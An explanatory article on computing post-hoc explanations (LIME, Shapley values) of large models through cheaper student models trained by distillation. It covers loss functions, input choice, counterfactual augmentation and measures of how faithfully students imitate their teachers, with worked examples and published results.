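# Explaining large AI models through cheaper imitation models

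## Explaining a costly model through a cheaper copy

Machine learning models with billions of parameters give answers without reasons that a person could check. Someone who relies on an answer, or an engineer who wants to repair the model, may want to know which parts of the input led to the answer. Post-hoc explanation techniques address this after training, without changing the model. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list the common forms: scores for input features, counterfactuals (what change would have altered the decision), examples, and surrogate models. Many of these techniques only require the ability to query the model. Vidal and Ferry also warn that explanations can be misleading, unstable, and open to manipulation.

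Most query-based techniques need many queries, and querying a large model is slow and expensive. An engineer can instead train a cheaper model, called the student or imitation model, to reproduce the outputs of the costly one, called the teacher. The engineer then computes the explanation on the student and reports it as an explanation of the teacher.

Here *f* is the teacher, *g* is the student, *x* is an input, and *t* is an explanation method, meaning any procedure that takes a model and an input and returns an explanation. The user wants *t*(*f*, *x*) but gets *t*(*g*, *x*). The main questions are when *t*(*g*, *x*) is close enough to *t*(*f*, *x*) to be worth reporting, and how anyone could tell without also computing *t*(*f*, *x*).

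### Attributions from masked inputs

Most of these explanations are attributions, which score each part of an input (a word, a sentence, a patch of an image, a column in a table) by how much it contributed to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can check this against medical knowledge of flu.

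If a model can only be queried, one gets such scores by removing parts of the input and observing the output. A masked input is a copy of the input with some parts deleted or replaced by a neutral filler, such as a grey patch. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods follow this recipe. The methods differ in how they remove parts, which behaviour of the model they track, and how they summarise the results for a human reader. A summary is needed because an input with *n* parts has 2ⁿ possible sets of parts to keep. The value function *v* gives the teacher's output for each set *S*, where *v*(*S*) is the output when only the parts in *S* remain.

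Suppose a sentiment model gives the two-word film review "not bad" a 0.7 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.4 with only "not" left, 0.1 with only "bad" left, and 0.5 with both words removed.

Leave-one-out removal takes one part at a time out of the complete input and records how far the output drops. Removing "not" lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.1, so "not" scores 0.6. Removing "bad" lowers it from 0.7 to 0.4, so "bad" scores 0.3. The method needs only one query per part plus one for the complete input. But it tests each word only with all the others present, and the two scores add up to 0.9, although the whole review moves the output by only 0.2 from its value with no words.

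The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 result in game theory on sharing credit among cooperating players, looks at every company a word could keep. Add the parts one at a time in a random order, note how much the output changes as each part enters, and average over all orders. As a formula, the score of part *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

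Here *N* is the set of all *n* parts, *S* runs over the sets that leave out *i*, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The review's two words can enter in two orders. "Not" changes the output by −0.1 when it enters first and by +0.6 when it enters after "bad", so its Shapley value is 0.25. "Bad" contributes −0.4 when it enters first and +0.3 when it enters second, which averages to −0.05. The scores now sum to 0.2, as they should. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) draws on older game theory to show that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one score per part. The scores add up to the output, measured from a baseline. Absent parts get zero. If a model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every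 context, its score does not fall.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, goes about it by regression. It draws random masked copies of the input, queries the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that lie closer to the original. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from the list of parts present, by keeping this weighted error small:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

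The sum runs over the masked copies *z*. The list of ones and zeros *z*′ records which parts survive in *z*, and π is the closeness weight. The non-zero coefficients are the attributions, and a cap on their number keeps the result short enough to read. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that yield Shapley values, which LIME's usual weights do not. Their version, Kernel SHAP, has become a standard way to estimate those values.

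These explanations can reveal problems that a model's accuracy doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The high-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

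### What the queries cost

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, estimate the cost for a user who wants to shorten a long prompt by dropping worked examples that do not help. One LIME explanation takes about 1,000 queries, so explaining a validation set of, say, 50 inputs takes 50,000. By their estimate, this would cost upwards of 100 dollars with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded.

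That is 0.2 cents a call. At the listed price of 2.50 dollars per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 0.2 cents buys 800 tokens of prompt and almost no output. The total rises in proportion to the length of the prompt. A hundred dollars is not much for a single study, but this user wants to save money on prompts and has to pay again for every trimmed version that needs testing, so the explanations can easily cost more than the shorter prompt saves.

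Exact Shapley values cost far more to compute. An input with 20 parts has 2²⁰ masked copies, a little over a million, so one explanation would cost about 2,100 dollars at the same rate. In practice, everyone uses a sample of the copies instead. Token prices change with each generation of models, but an explanation that takes 1,000 queries still costs roughly a thousand times as much as the answer it explains.

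### Where a student saves effort

The most obvious saving is in calls to the teacher. Suppose the engineer spends 10,000 calls on training data for a student that covers all 50 inputs. The 50,000 explanation queries then go to the student, which costs almost nothing to run. This cuts the number of teacher calls to a fifth, and explaining a fifty-first input requires no more of them. Whether 10,000 calls would be enough depends on the task. *ProxySPEX* (2025) applies the same idea to a single input. It queries a language model on randomly masked copies of the input and fits gradient-boosted trees to the answers. These are a sum of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees predict the model's outputs for masks that were not queried, and *ProxySPEX* extracts from them the effects of words and combinations of words.

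Some students also have a form that lets one calculate attributions directly, without sampling. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the branching structure and, as Covert and colleagues note, finishes in polynomial time, while the general calculation needs all 2ⁿ subsets of n features. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) presents ProxySHAP, which fits trees to the teacher's outputs and computes Shapley-type scores from their structure. Scores calculated in these ways are exact for the student, but they include any error the student makes in imitating the teacher.

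A student can also stand in for a teacher whose internals are inaccessible. Many techniques for studying a network need its weights and internal activations, which the providers of closed models do not release. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surrogate Fidelity* that the interfaces of most widely deployed language models expose, at best, the log-probabilities of a few likely next tokens. They had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their experiments because those models exposed none. An engineer can inspect anything inside a student, but training on outputs alone does not force the student's internal workings to resemble the teacher's. Studying a student to learn about the teacher's internals therefore probably requires more evidence than any other use of a student.

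A student may not offer all of these savings. A linear student makes attributions trivial to compute but may imitate badly. A small neural network may imitate well and be open to inspection, but each set of Shapley values still takes thousands of queries, each using little compute.

### LIME as a student

LIME's linear model is a student that learns from the teacher's outputs on a set of inputs, takes little compute to run, and provides the explanation that the user sees. Unlike other students, it covers only the area around one input, and LIME discards it after use. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, therefore class LIME as a local surrogate method, where a surrogate is an interpretable model that copies another model's behaviour. Lundberg and Lee treat any explanation of a prediction as itself a model.

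So anyone who objects in principle to explaining one model through another must also object to LIME. LIME's student doesn't save calls to the teacher, because the 1,000 queries are its training set. Its limits are small-scale examples of the limits of students in general. If the teacher is highly non-linear even near *x*, no linear model will fit it well. If a teacher labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can express the reason. Ribeiro and colleagues raise both problems, and suggest measuring the linear model's fit on the sampled copies and showing the user the result.

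### Models that resemble students

An amortised explainer is a network that learns to output explanations. The best-known example is FastSHAP, from Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), which estimates an input's Shapley values in a single pass. Training it doesn't require true Shapley values, because its training objective is the same kind of weighted regression that Kernel SHAP solves afresh for each input. On tabular data about news articles, census records and bankruptcies, Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations to match FastSHAP's accuracy. But a FastSHAP explainer cannot predict the teacher's answers, and users cannot compute other kinds of explanation from it. The default FastSHAP set-up does, however, also train a student, a second network that predicts the teacher's output from masked inputs.

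Engineers also distil large models into small ones purely to make them cheaper to deploy. The training is much the same, but the aim is different, which matters when the large model is wrong. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, recommend training the small model partly on the correct labels, and report that where it cannot match the large model exactly, erring towards the correct answer helps. This is good for a product but bad for an explanation, because a small model that avoids the large model's mistakes cannot be used to find out why the large model made them.

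An untrained proxy is an existing smaller model that stands in for the teacher without having been trained to imitate it. Liu and colleagues propose using such proxies to cut the cost described above. They compute explanations on small models, such as those in the open Qwen and Llama families, and use these explanations for GPT-4o once a statistical screening suggests that the two models agree well enough. This approach relies on the observation that large language models tend to behave alike, whereas a student is trained on the teacher's own outputs.

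### Origins

The practice is older than large neural networks. Engineers who simulate physical systems have long had programs too slow to run as often as they would like. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, described how to choose the runs, fit a faster predictor to their output, and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. In the 1990s researchers began to copy neural networks to understand them. For example, Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried a trained network to grow a decision tree that people could read.

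Researchers separately developed copying as a way to make models faster. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models, into single small models that could run on devices as limited as hearing aids. Hinton and colleagues generalised this in 2015 as knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. In their example, a good classifier gives an image of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. Such ratios contain information about how the teacher generalises. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities.

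### Output fidelity and explanation fidelity

A student's quality can be measured in two ways. Output fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's on a stated set of inputs. The set has to be stated because a student can match its teacher on ordinary text but not on masked text, which is very different from the text in ordinary use. Explanation fidelity is how closely an explanation computed on the student describes the teacher's behaviour.

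High output fidelity does not guarantee high explanation fidelity. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven existing language models in pairs and found that, overall, the models agreed considerably more on answers than on which parts of the prompt mattered. These models had not been trained to imitate one another, so the result may not apply to students, which are trained directly to match the teacher's outputs. But it is easy to construct a student with the same gap. For example, a student might give "not bad" a score of 0.7 and the empty review 0.5, just as the teacher does, but give 0.65 to "not" alone and 0.55 to "bad" alone. Its Shapley values are then 0.15 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad", while the teacher's are 0.25 and −0.05. "Bad" therefore raises the score in the student's explanation but lowers it in the teacher's, and comparing the two models' scores on the complete review would not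 reveal this difference.

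## Training a student on its teacher's inputs and outputs

To train a student, an engineer chooses a set of inputs, queries the teacher on each one, records the outputs and fits the student to them. The engineer then tests the student on inputs that were not in the training set. Fitting means searching among models of some permitted kind, such as small neural networks or decision trees, for the one with the lowest average error

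$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\bigl(g(x_i),\, f(x_i)\bigr)$$

Here *m* is the number of inputs and *d* measures how far the student's output is from the teacher's.

*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) describes a typical run with language models. The experimenters gave the teacher a set of training prompts and a separate set of test prompts, and saved its responses. They then used the 4,000 training responses to fine-tune the student, which received only text from the teacher. They did the fine-tuning with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen.

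The test inputs should resemble the inputs the engineer will later give the student. If the explanations will use masked copies of new film reviews, the test set should contain masked copies of reviews that the student has not seen in any form. Newly masked copies of the training reviews would make the test too easy.

### Why the labels come from the teacher

The student learns from *f*(*x*), the teacher's output, even when the engineer knows the true answer. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) had 1.1 million labelled speech samples but trained their students without the labels. They point out that a perfect copy of the teacher also makes all of the teacher's mistakes.

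To explain the teacher, a student must reproduce the teacher's mistakes. A student trained on the true topics of the atheist and Christian posts, for example, might rely on religious vocabulary, and its explanations would not reveal that the teacher uses the header word "Posting". High accuracy can even be a sign of poor copying. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained students that were more accurate than their teachers, which they note can only happen when the copying has failed.

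### What to record

The simplest output to record is the teacher's label, but labels leave out the teacher's probabilities. In the "not bad" example, removing "not" lowers the probability of a positive review from 0.7 to 0.1, and removing "bad" lowers it to 0.4. Both removals change the label to negative, so the labels don't show that removing "not" lowers the probability twice as much.

Probabilities do show this, though very small ones have little effect on training. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, one handwritten 2 gets a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while another gets the reverse. The difference shows which 2 looks more like a 3, but both probabilities are so close to zero that ignoring them barely increases the student's training error.

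Logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities in its last step, make such differences visible. In an example from Ba and Caruana, the probabilities 2×10⁻⁹, 4×10⁻⁵ and 0.9999 correspond to logits of 10, 20 and 30. Logits of −10, 0 and 10 give the same probabilities, and Ba and Caruana consider it an advantage that a student trained on logits can tell the two cases apart. This advantage matters for explaining the teacher only if the explanation is about a raw logit, because adding a constant to every logit changes neither the answer nor any probability.

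An engineer with full access to the teacher can also record its internal activations, or even its attributions, and train the student to match them. But closed models often return only text.

The standard method in that case, according to *SODA* (2026), is sequence-level distillation, which fine-tunes the student to give a high probability to the text that the teacher wrote. The loss is

$$-\sum_{i} \log p_g(y_i \mid x_i)$$

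where *y* is the teacher's response to prompt *x*, and *p* is the probability that the student gives to that response. An engineer who needs probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times. If the teacher answers "positive" in 70 of 100 tries, its probability is about 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.05. This costs 100 times as many calls, which uses up much of the saving that the student was supposed to bring. It also requires ordinary random sampling. The experimenters in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* used a setting that makes the teacher return its likeliest words nearly every time. That gives cleaner training text but hides how unsure the teacher was.

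### The distillation loss

When the teacher's logits are available, most engineers use a loss that goes back to Hinton and colleagues. It first softens the probabilities with a temperature *T*. Option *i*, with logit *z*, gets the probability

$$q_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature 1. At temperature 4 they give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order stays the same, but the unlikely options now have enough weight to influence the training. In the form that Stanton and colleagues use, the whole loss for one input is

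$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log q_y^{(1)} \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)}$$

where *p* stands for the teacher's probabilities, *q* for the student's, *y* for the true answer, and α for the weight on true answers. The second term is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor *T*² is there because softening shrinks the gradients of that term by about 1/*T*², and without it a change of temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

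Suppose the teacher's logits are 4, 2 and 0, and a student matches them except for one that is 2 too low. At temperature 1, this error adds about 19 times as much to the student's loss when it is in the first logit as when it is in the third. At temperature 4, it adds less than twice as much, and at very high temperatures the difference disappears. At those temperatures, *e*^(*z*/*T*) is close to 1 + *z*/*T*, and if both models' logits average zero, the gradient for each logit becomes proportional to the student's logit minus the teacher's. The student is then minimising the squared difference between the logits. Ba and Caruana trained on that squared difference directly, and it worked better than the probability-based losses they tried.

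Hinton and colleagues recommend a small α because they wanted an accurate model, but for imitation α should be zero. Suppose the three-option teacher is wrong and the true answer is the second option, which it gives a probability of 0.12. With *T* = 1 and α = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are the average of the teacher's and the true label's, which is 0.43, 0.56 and 0.01. A student that minimises this loss perfectly therefore chooses the second option, while its teacher chooses the first. With α = 0.1 the student still gives the teacher's answer, but it gives the first option a probability of 0.78 instead of the teacher's 0.87. For this reason, Stanton and colleagues, who were studying how well students copy, set α to zero in all their main experiments.

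### Choosing the inputs

With α at zero, training doesn't require the true answers, so the engineer can use any input that the teacher accepts. The choice of inputs probably matters more than any other choice, because the student learns about the teacher only from its outputs on those inputs.

A student can be trained on the same data as its teacher, but the teacher may have overfitted that data, so its outputs there may differ from those it gives on new inputs. Stanton and colleagues split a set of labelled photographs in two and trained teachers on one half. Students trained on the other half matched their teachers better on test images than students trained on the teachers' half, although they were less accurate. Training on both halves gave the best results overall. Ba and Caruana recommend using a large pool of unlabelled inputs, and for one image task they added a million unlabelled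 pictures to the 50,000 in the training set.

When real inputs run out, one can generate more. Stanton and colleagues added pictures from an image generator, and their students matched the teacher better on test images. Adding random noise or unrelated pictures made the match worse. More varied inputs also made training harder, and students matched the teacher less often on the inputs they had trained on.

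A student can sometimes learn about inputs that are missing from its training set. Hinton and colleagues trained a student to copy a digit classifier using images that included no 3s. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because one number, its overall bias toward answering "3", was too low. After they corrected that number, the student read 98.6% of the threes correctly. It had evidently learned a good deal about what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits. But a student that saw only 7s and 8s still misread 13.2% of the test digits after a similar correction.

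For attributions, the most relevant training inputs are masked copies, since the explanation method will query the student on those. The way the masks are drawn should depend on the type of explanation. If an engineer keeps each of 20 words with probability one half, only about one copy in 50,000 has 19 or more words left. Leave-one-out scores are computed from those copies, so they would depend on how the student extrapolates to inputs that were rare in its training. Shapley values give every set size equal weight, so it probably makes sense to draw the number of surviving words uniformly first and then choose the words.

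### Counterfactual inputs when examples are few

Sometimes only a few dozen suitable inputs exist. In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues add counterfactual inputs, which are minimal edits that flip the teacher's answer. They ask GPT-4o to reverse a sentence's label with the smallest possible change, for instance from "I love this movie" to "I dislike this movie". They then check that the teacher's answer flips, and train the student on the original and the edit together.

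They tested this on five sentiment tasks and one grammar task, with between 8 and 512 training examples. In the counterfactual condition, half of the examples were edits, which kept the total the same as for ordinary distillation. The table gives the test accuracy, averaged over five runs, of a 44-million-parameter student with a 100-million-parameter teacher. Each cell lists the result for ordinary distillation first, then the result with counterfactuals.

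| Task | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 67.1 → 75.8 | 78.9 → 81.2 | 84.6 → 86.0 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 69.3 → 73.9 | 74.7 → 76.9 | 77.1 → 79.1 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 71.4 → 83.5 | 89.6 → 89.9 | 91.7 → 91.3 |
| Film review snippets (SST2) | 61.7 → 71.9 | 82.0 → 82.7 | 89.9 → 89.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 71.4 → 74.0 | 87.8 → 87.4 | 91.6 → 91.3 |
| Tweets | 58.0 → 62.9 | 69.0 → 75.4 | 80.2 → 78.4 |

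The gains are large with 8 examples but mostly disappear with 512. They also depend on the models. With a Qwen2.5 teacher and student, counterfactuals lowered accuracy on tweets from 58.6% to 55.6% with 8 examples.

These results are accuracies, and the training loss included the true labels, so they are only indirect evidence about imitation. They still show that the counterfactual student was the better copy at 8 examples, if all the models faced the same test examples. The teacher scored 95.8% on the film review snippets. Because the choice is two-way, a student with 61.7% accuracy must agree with the teacher on between 57.5% and 65.9% of the snippets. The counterfactual student, with 71.9%, must agree on between 67.7% and 76.1%. At 512 examples the two ranges overlap almost completely, so the accuracies don't show which student was the better copy.

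Hamman and colleagues give two mathematical reasons why counterfactuals should help. First, in logistic regression, an input that the teacher assigns probability *p* carries information in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at the decision boundary, where *p* is 0.5, and about 0.05 where *p* is 0.95. The second reason is geometric: the teacher's answer flips somewhere on the line between an input and its counterfactual. If the student agrees with the teacher at both ends, its answer flips on the same line, so the two flipping points can't be farther apart than the input and its counterfactual. If no such pair is more than δ apart, and every point on either model's boundary is within ε of a flipping point, then the two boundaries are never more than δ + ε apart.

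The geometric argument assumes that the student's answer changes only near the training pairs. Nobody has checked this, and with eight examples, a change far from all the pairs seems like the most likely way for the student to fail. The logistic regression argument doesn't quite fit the method either, because "I dislike this movie" is probably not near the boundary, and Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may not find the closest counterfactual. The edits may help mainly because each pair differs in only a few words, so the student can learn which words matter.

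For explanations, this has both benefits and drawbacks, because GPT-4o edits the words that *ought* to matter. It would rewrite the religious content of a post but leave the word "Posting" in the header unchanged. Checking that the teacher's answer flips doesn't catch this, so the student could fail to learn the shortcut that an explanation should reveal.

*COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) extends the method to models that write answers to questions about a passage. They edit the passage so that it supports a different answer, and they do measure agreement, using the word overlap between the teacher's and student's answers. With T5 models, students trained with the edited passages averaged 71.5, compared with 68.5 for the comparison students. However, the comparison students had trained on the examples where the teacher was least sure, which make poor training data by themselves. In a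 separate test, students trained on 100 such examples scored 66.0 against the correct answers, while students trained on 100 of the other examples scored 72 to 73. The T5 students trained with the edited passages averaged 69.3 on the same measure. An engineer might therefore do just as well by choosing examples on which the teacher is confident and skipping the edits.

### Global and local students

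*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of student by the inputs they train on. A global student trains on the teacher's whole training set, or on a representative sample of the inputs the teacher normally receives. A local student trains only on inputs near one input *x*. LIME's linear model is local, and so are the trees that *ProxySPEX* fits to masked copies of one prompt.

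A global student can show how the teacher behaves in general, such as which words it relies on across all reviews. It can also explain the teacher's output for a single input, if it is accurate enough around that input. A local student can explain only one output, and its explanation may be wrong for another review.

The advantage of a local student is that it can be much simpler. A linear student of all film reviews has one weight for "bad", which will surely be negative. But in the review "not bad", adding "bad" to "not" raises the teacher's probability that the review is positive from 0.4 to 0.7. A linear student fitted to three inputs, the full review and the two copies with one word missing, gives "bad" a weight of +0.3 and "not" a weight of +0.6. These weights are correct for removing either word, but not for removing both, because the student predicts a probability of −0.2 for the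 empty review, where the teacher gives 0.5.

Unlike a global student, a local student also needs new teacher calls for every explanation. The training set for a global student used for attribution should include masked copies of many different inputs, as it does for the second network that FastSHAP trains.

### How large a student to train

A larger student can in principle copy more of its teacher, but it takes more computation to run and is harder to interpret. Ba and Caruana trained networks with a single hidden layer to copy an ensemble of nine deep networks that recognised speech sounds. The ensemble had about 125 million parameters and an error rate of 18.5%. A student with 12 million parameters had an error rate of 21.6%. The best student, with 180 million, reached 20.0%, so it was larger than the ensemble but still less accurate. Ba and Caruana attributed this to a lack of unlabelled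 data. At about one million parameters, students were no more accurate than networks of the same size trained on the true labels. In a separate study, Stanton and colleagues found that enlarging the student hardly improved its agreement with an ensemble teacher.

The temperature influences what a small student leaves out. In Hinton and colleagues' digit experiment, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well when the student had 300 or more units per layer, but temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly better when it had 30. At these lower temperatures, a student uses less of its capacity to match the teacher on options to which the teacher assigns very low probabilities. This is reasonable if the explanations concern only the teacher's top answer, but not if a user wants to know why the teacher assigned another option a low probability.

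Students that people can read are far smaller still. Burkart and Huber give a decision tree of depth three as an example of an interpretable model. Such a tree has at most eight leaves, so if each leaf holds one fixed output, it can give only eight different outputs, however many the teacher gives. A tree of depth ten can give up to 1,024, but few people would read all of it. A network with 44 million parameters may copy the teacher much better than either tree, but nobody can read it, so the engineer still has to run an attribution method on it.

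## How closely students match their teachers' outputs

Before computing explanations on a student, an engineer should check how good a copy it is. For classifiers, the simplest measure is top-label agreement, the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same answer:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\Bigl[\arg\max_j p_j(x_i) = \arg\max_j q_j(x_i)\Bigr]$$

*m* is the number of test inputs, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities the teacher and student give option *j*. The bracket equals 1 when the teacher and student have the same top option and 0 otherwise.

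Agreement ignores how sure the models are. Suppose the teacher gives a film review a 0.51 probability of being positive. A student that gives it 0.99 agrees with the teacher, while a student that gives it 0.49 disagrees, although its output is far closer. The average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_j p_j(x_i)\,\log\frac{p_j(x_i)}{q_j(x_i)}$$

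The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are equal. In the example, it is 1.57 for the student with 0.99 and 0.0008 for the student with 0.49. The order of the models matters. With the teacher at 0.99 and the student at 0.51, the divergence is 0.62. It is largest when the student assigns almost no probability to an answer that has a fair probability under the teacher.

For numerical outputs, such as a price or a single probability, the common measure is R squared:

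$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \bigl(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \bigl(f(x_i) - \bar f\,\bigr)^2}$$

where *f̄* is the teacher's average output. A perfect copy scores 1, and a student that always outputs the teacher's average scores 0. A student can also score below zero. For the review "not bad", the teacher gave 0.7 to both words, 0.4 to "not", 0.1 to "bad" and 0.5 to the empty review, and the student gave 0.7, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.5. The student is exactly right on two of the four inputs, but its R squared is −0.41, so a constant guess of 0.425 would have been a better copy.

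### Agreement without imitation

Accurate models agree with each other even when neither has copied the other. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independent models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. On 100 questions, the best model gets 5 wrong and the middle one gets 25 wrong, so both must be right on at least 70. The weakest model can agree with the best on at most 60, which are the 55 it gets right and the 5 the best model gets wrong. Judged by agreement alone, the middle model would look like a better copy of the best model than the weakest does, even though neither was trained to imitate it.

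To test whether a student agrees with its teacher through imitation or only because both are accurate, Stanton and colleagues trained a second teacher independently of the first and distilled a second student from it by the same procedure. They then measured how often the second student agreed with the first teacher. If it agrees about as often as the first student does, the first student's agreement comes from general accuracy and not from imitation. In many of their experiments with photographs, the second student agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as the first student did.

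An accurate student can agree with an accurate teacher on most inputs without having learned the teacher's shortcuts, so an explanation based on the student can miss them. For example, a student that matched the atheism classifier's 94% accuracy without relying on the word "Posting", as the classifier did, would still agree with it on at least 88% of the held-out posts.

### Digits and photographs

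A student can match its teacher almost perfectly. Stanton and colleagues trained a small teacher network, LeNet-5, on only 200 handwritten digits from MNIST, and it reached about 85% accuracy. They then trained a student with the same architecture on the teacher's outputs for all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 698,000 further images of handwritten characters. With enough of these images, the student gave the same answer as the teacher on over 99% of the test digits. This result hardly needs a control, because the teacher misread about 15% of the digits and a student could only reach 99% agreement by copying most of those mistakes.

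The same approach worked much less well with ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The student again had the teacher's architecture. It matched the teacher on fewer than 80% of the test photographs, even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 artificial images to the training set.

Ensembles were easier to copy than single networks. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, agreement was 85.5% with one network as the teacher and 88.4% with five. On film reviews, it rose from 86.5% to 90.8%. Stanton and colleagues suggest that averaging several networks smooths the probabilities of unlikely answers, which may make them easier to match.

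### Too little data or failed training

A student with the same architecture as its teacher would be a perfect copy if it had the same weights, so a lack of capacity can't explain the gap on CIFAR-100. Stanton and colleagues considered two other explanations. One is that many different students could match the teacher on the training inputs and still differ from it elsewhere. The other is that the optimisation fails, so the student doesn't match the teacher even on the training inputs.

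Identifiability does not seem to be the main problem, since more varied inputs should largely solve it but helped only a little. Stanton and colleagues tried many ways of varying the training photographs, with an ensemble of five networks as the teacher. The best method, which blends pairs of photographs, brought agreement on test photographs to 86%, compared with 84.5% for simple flips and crops at the same temperature. Training on photographs that the teacher had not seen brought agreement to about 85% at best.

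To test whether optimisation had failed, the researchers measured how often students agreed with their teachers on the training images. With 50,000 artificial images in the training set, a student with its teacher's architecture matched the teacher on 95% of its training images. When the researchers rotated the photographs, flipped them vertically and changed their colours, it matched on only 60%. A lack of data can't explain these failures, because the student had seen the teacher's output for every image. Oddly, students trained with this combination of changes agreed with the teacher on test photographs more often than some students that had matched it better in training.

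Longer training helped only a little. Stanton and colleagues switched to a smaller network, ResNet-20, for both teacher and student. Agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. A different optimiser, Adam, did worse.

They then started the student from a mix of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mix, the student still ended up a poor copy. At 37.5%, it reached nearly 100% agreement. So a perfect solution exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it unless it starts nearby. Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights didn't help. Agreement on test photographs was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from random weights. Starting near the teacher's final weights is of little use for explanation, since it requires access to those weights and a student as large as the teacher.

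In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained teachers on 60,000 small images in ten classes, and students on up to 20 times as many images from the same source. As the students' training set grew, their agreement with their teachers on training images and on test images converged, but to a value below 100%, even when the student was larger than the teacher. The gap between the two agreement rates was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so 20 times as much data would leave about 22% of it.

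This fits the diagnosis of failed optimisation, because extra data closed the gap between training and test agreement but did not make the match perfect on either. Lanzillotta and colleagues warn that they had not tuned the training settings, which suited the small networks especially badly, so better training might improve the best achievable match. In their experiments, higher temperatures made students more accurate but worse at matching the teacher on the training images. Stanton and colleagues, however, got better agreement on test images at a temperature of 4 than at 1. An engineer who wants a good copy should therefore choose the temperature by fidelity on test inputs, not by accuracy.

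### How much the teacher adds

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained over 4,000 models to find out how much of a student's agreement with its teacher comes from learning from that teacher. One control trained only on the true labels. The other trained with the distillation loss but received the same probability for every option instead of the teacher's probabilities, so it could learn nothing about the teacher.

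The table gives the percentage of test inputs on which each model's top answer differed from the teacher's. The students put 90% of the weight on the teacher's outputs and 10% on the true labels. For the control with equal probabilities, the table shows the best result over three weightings.

| Task | Control: labels only | Control: equal probabilities | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, same architecture | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
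| Tiny ImageNet, same architecture | 15.3 | 19.0 | 15.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, same architecture, teacher trained on altered images | 19.6 | 19.5 | 13.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, smaller student | 49.8 | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| ImageNet, smaller student | 26.4 | 25.9 | 23.5 |
| Spoken commands, same architecture | 14.4 | 12.5 | 11.4 |
| Next character in Shakespeare, same architecture | 24.6 | 24.2 | 18.2 |
| Next character in Shakespeare, smaller student | 25.2 | 25.2 | 21.4 |

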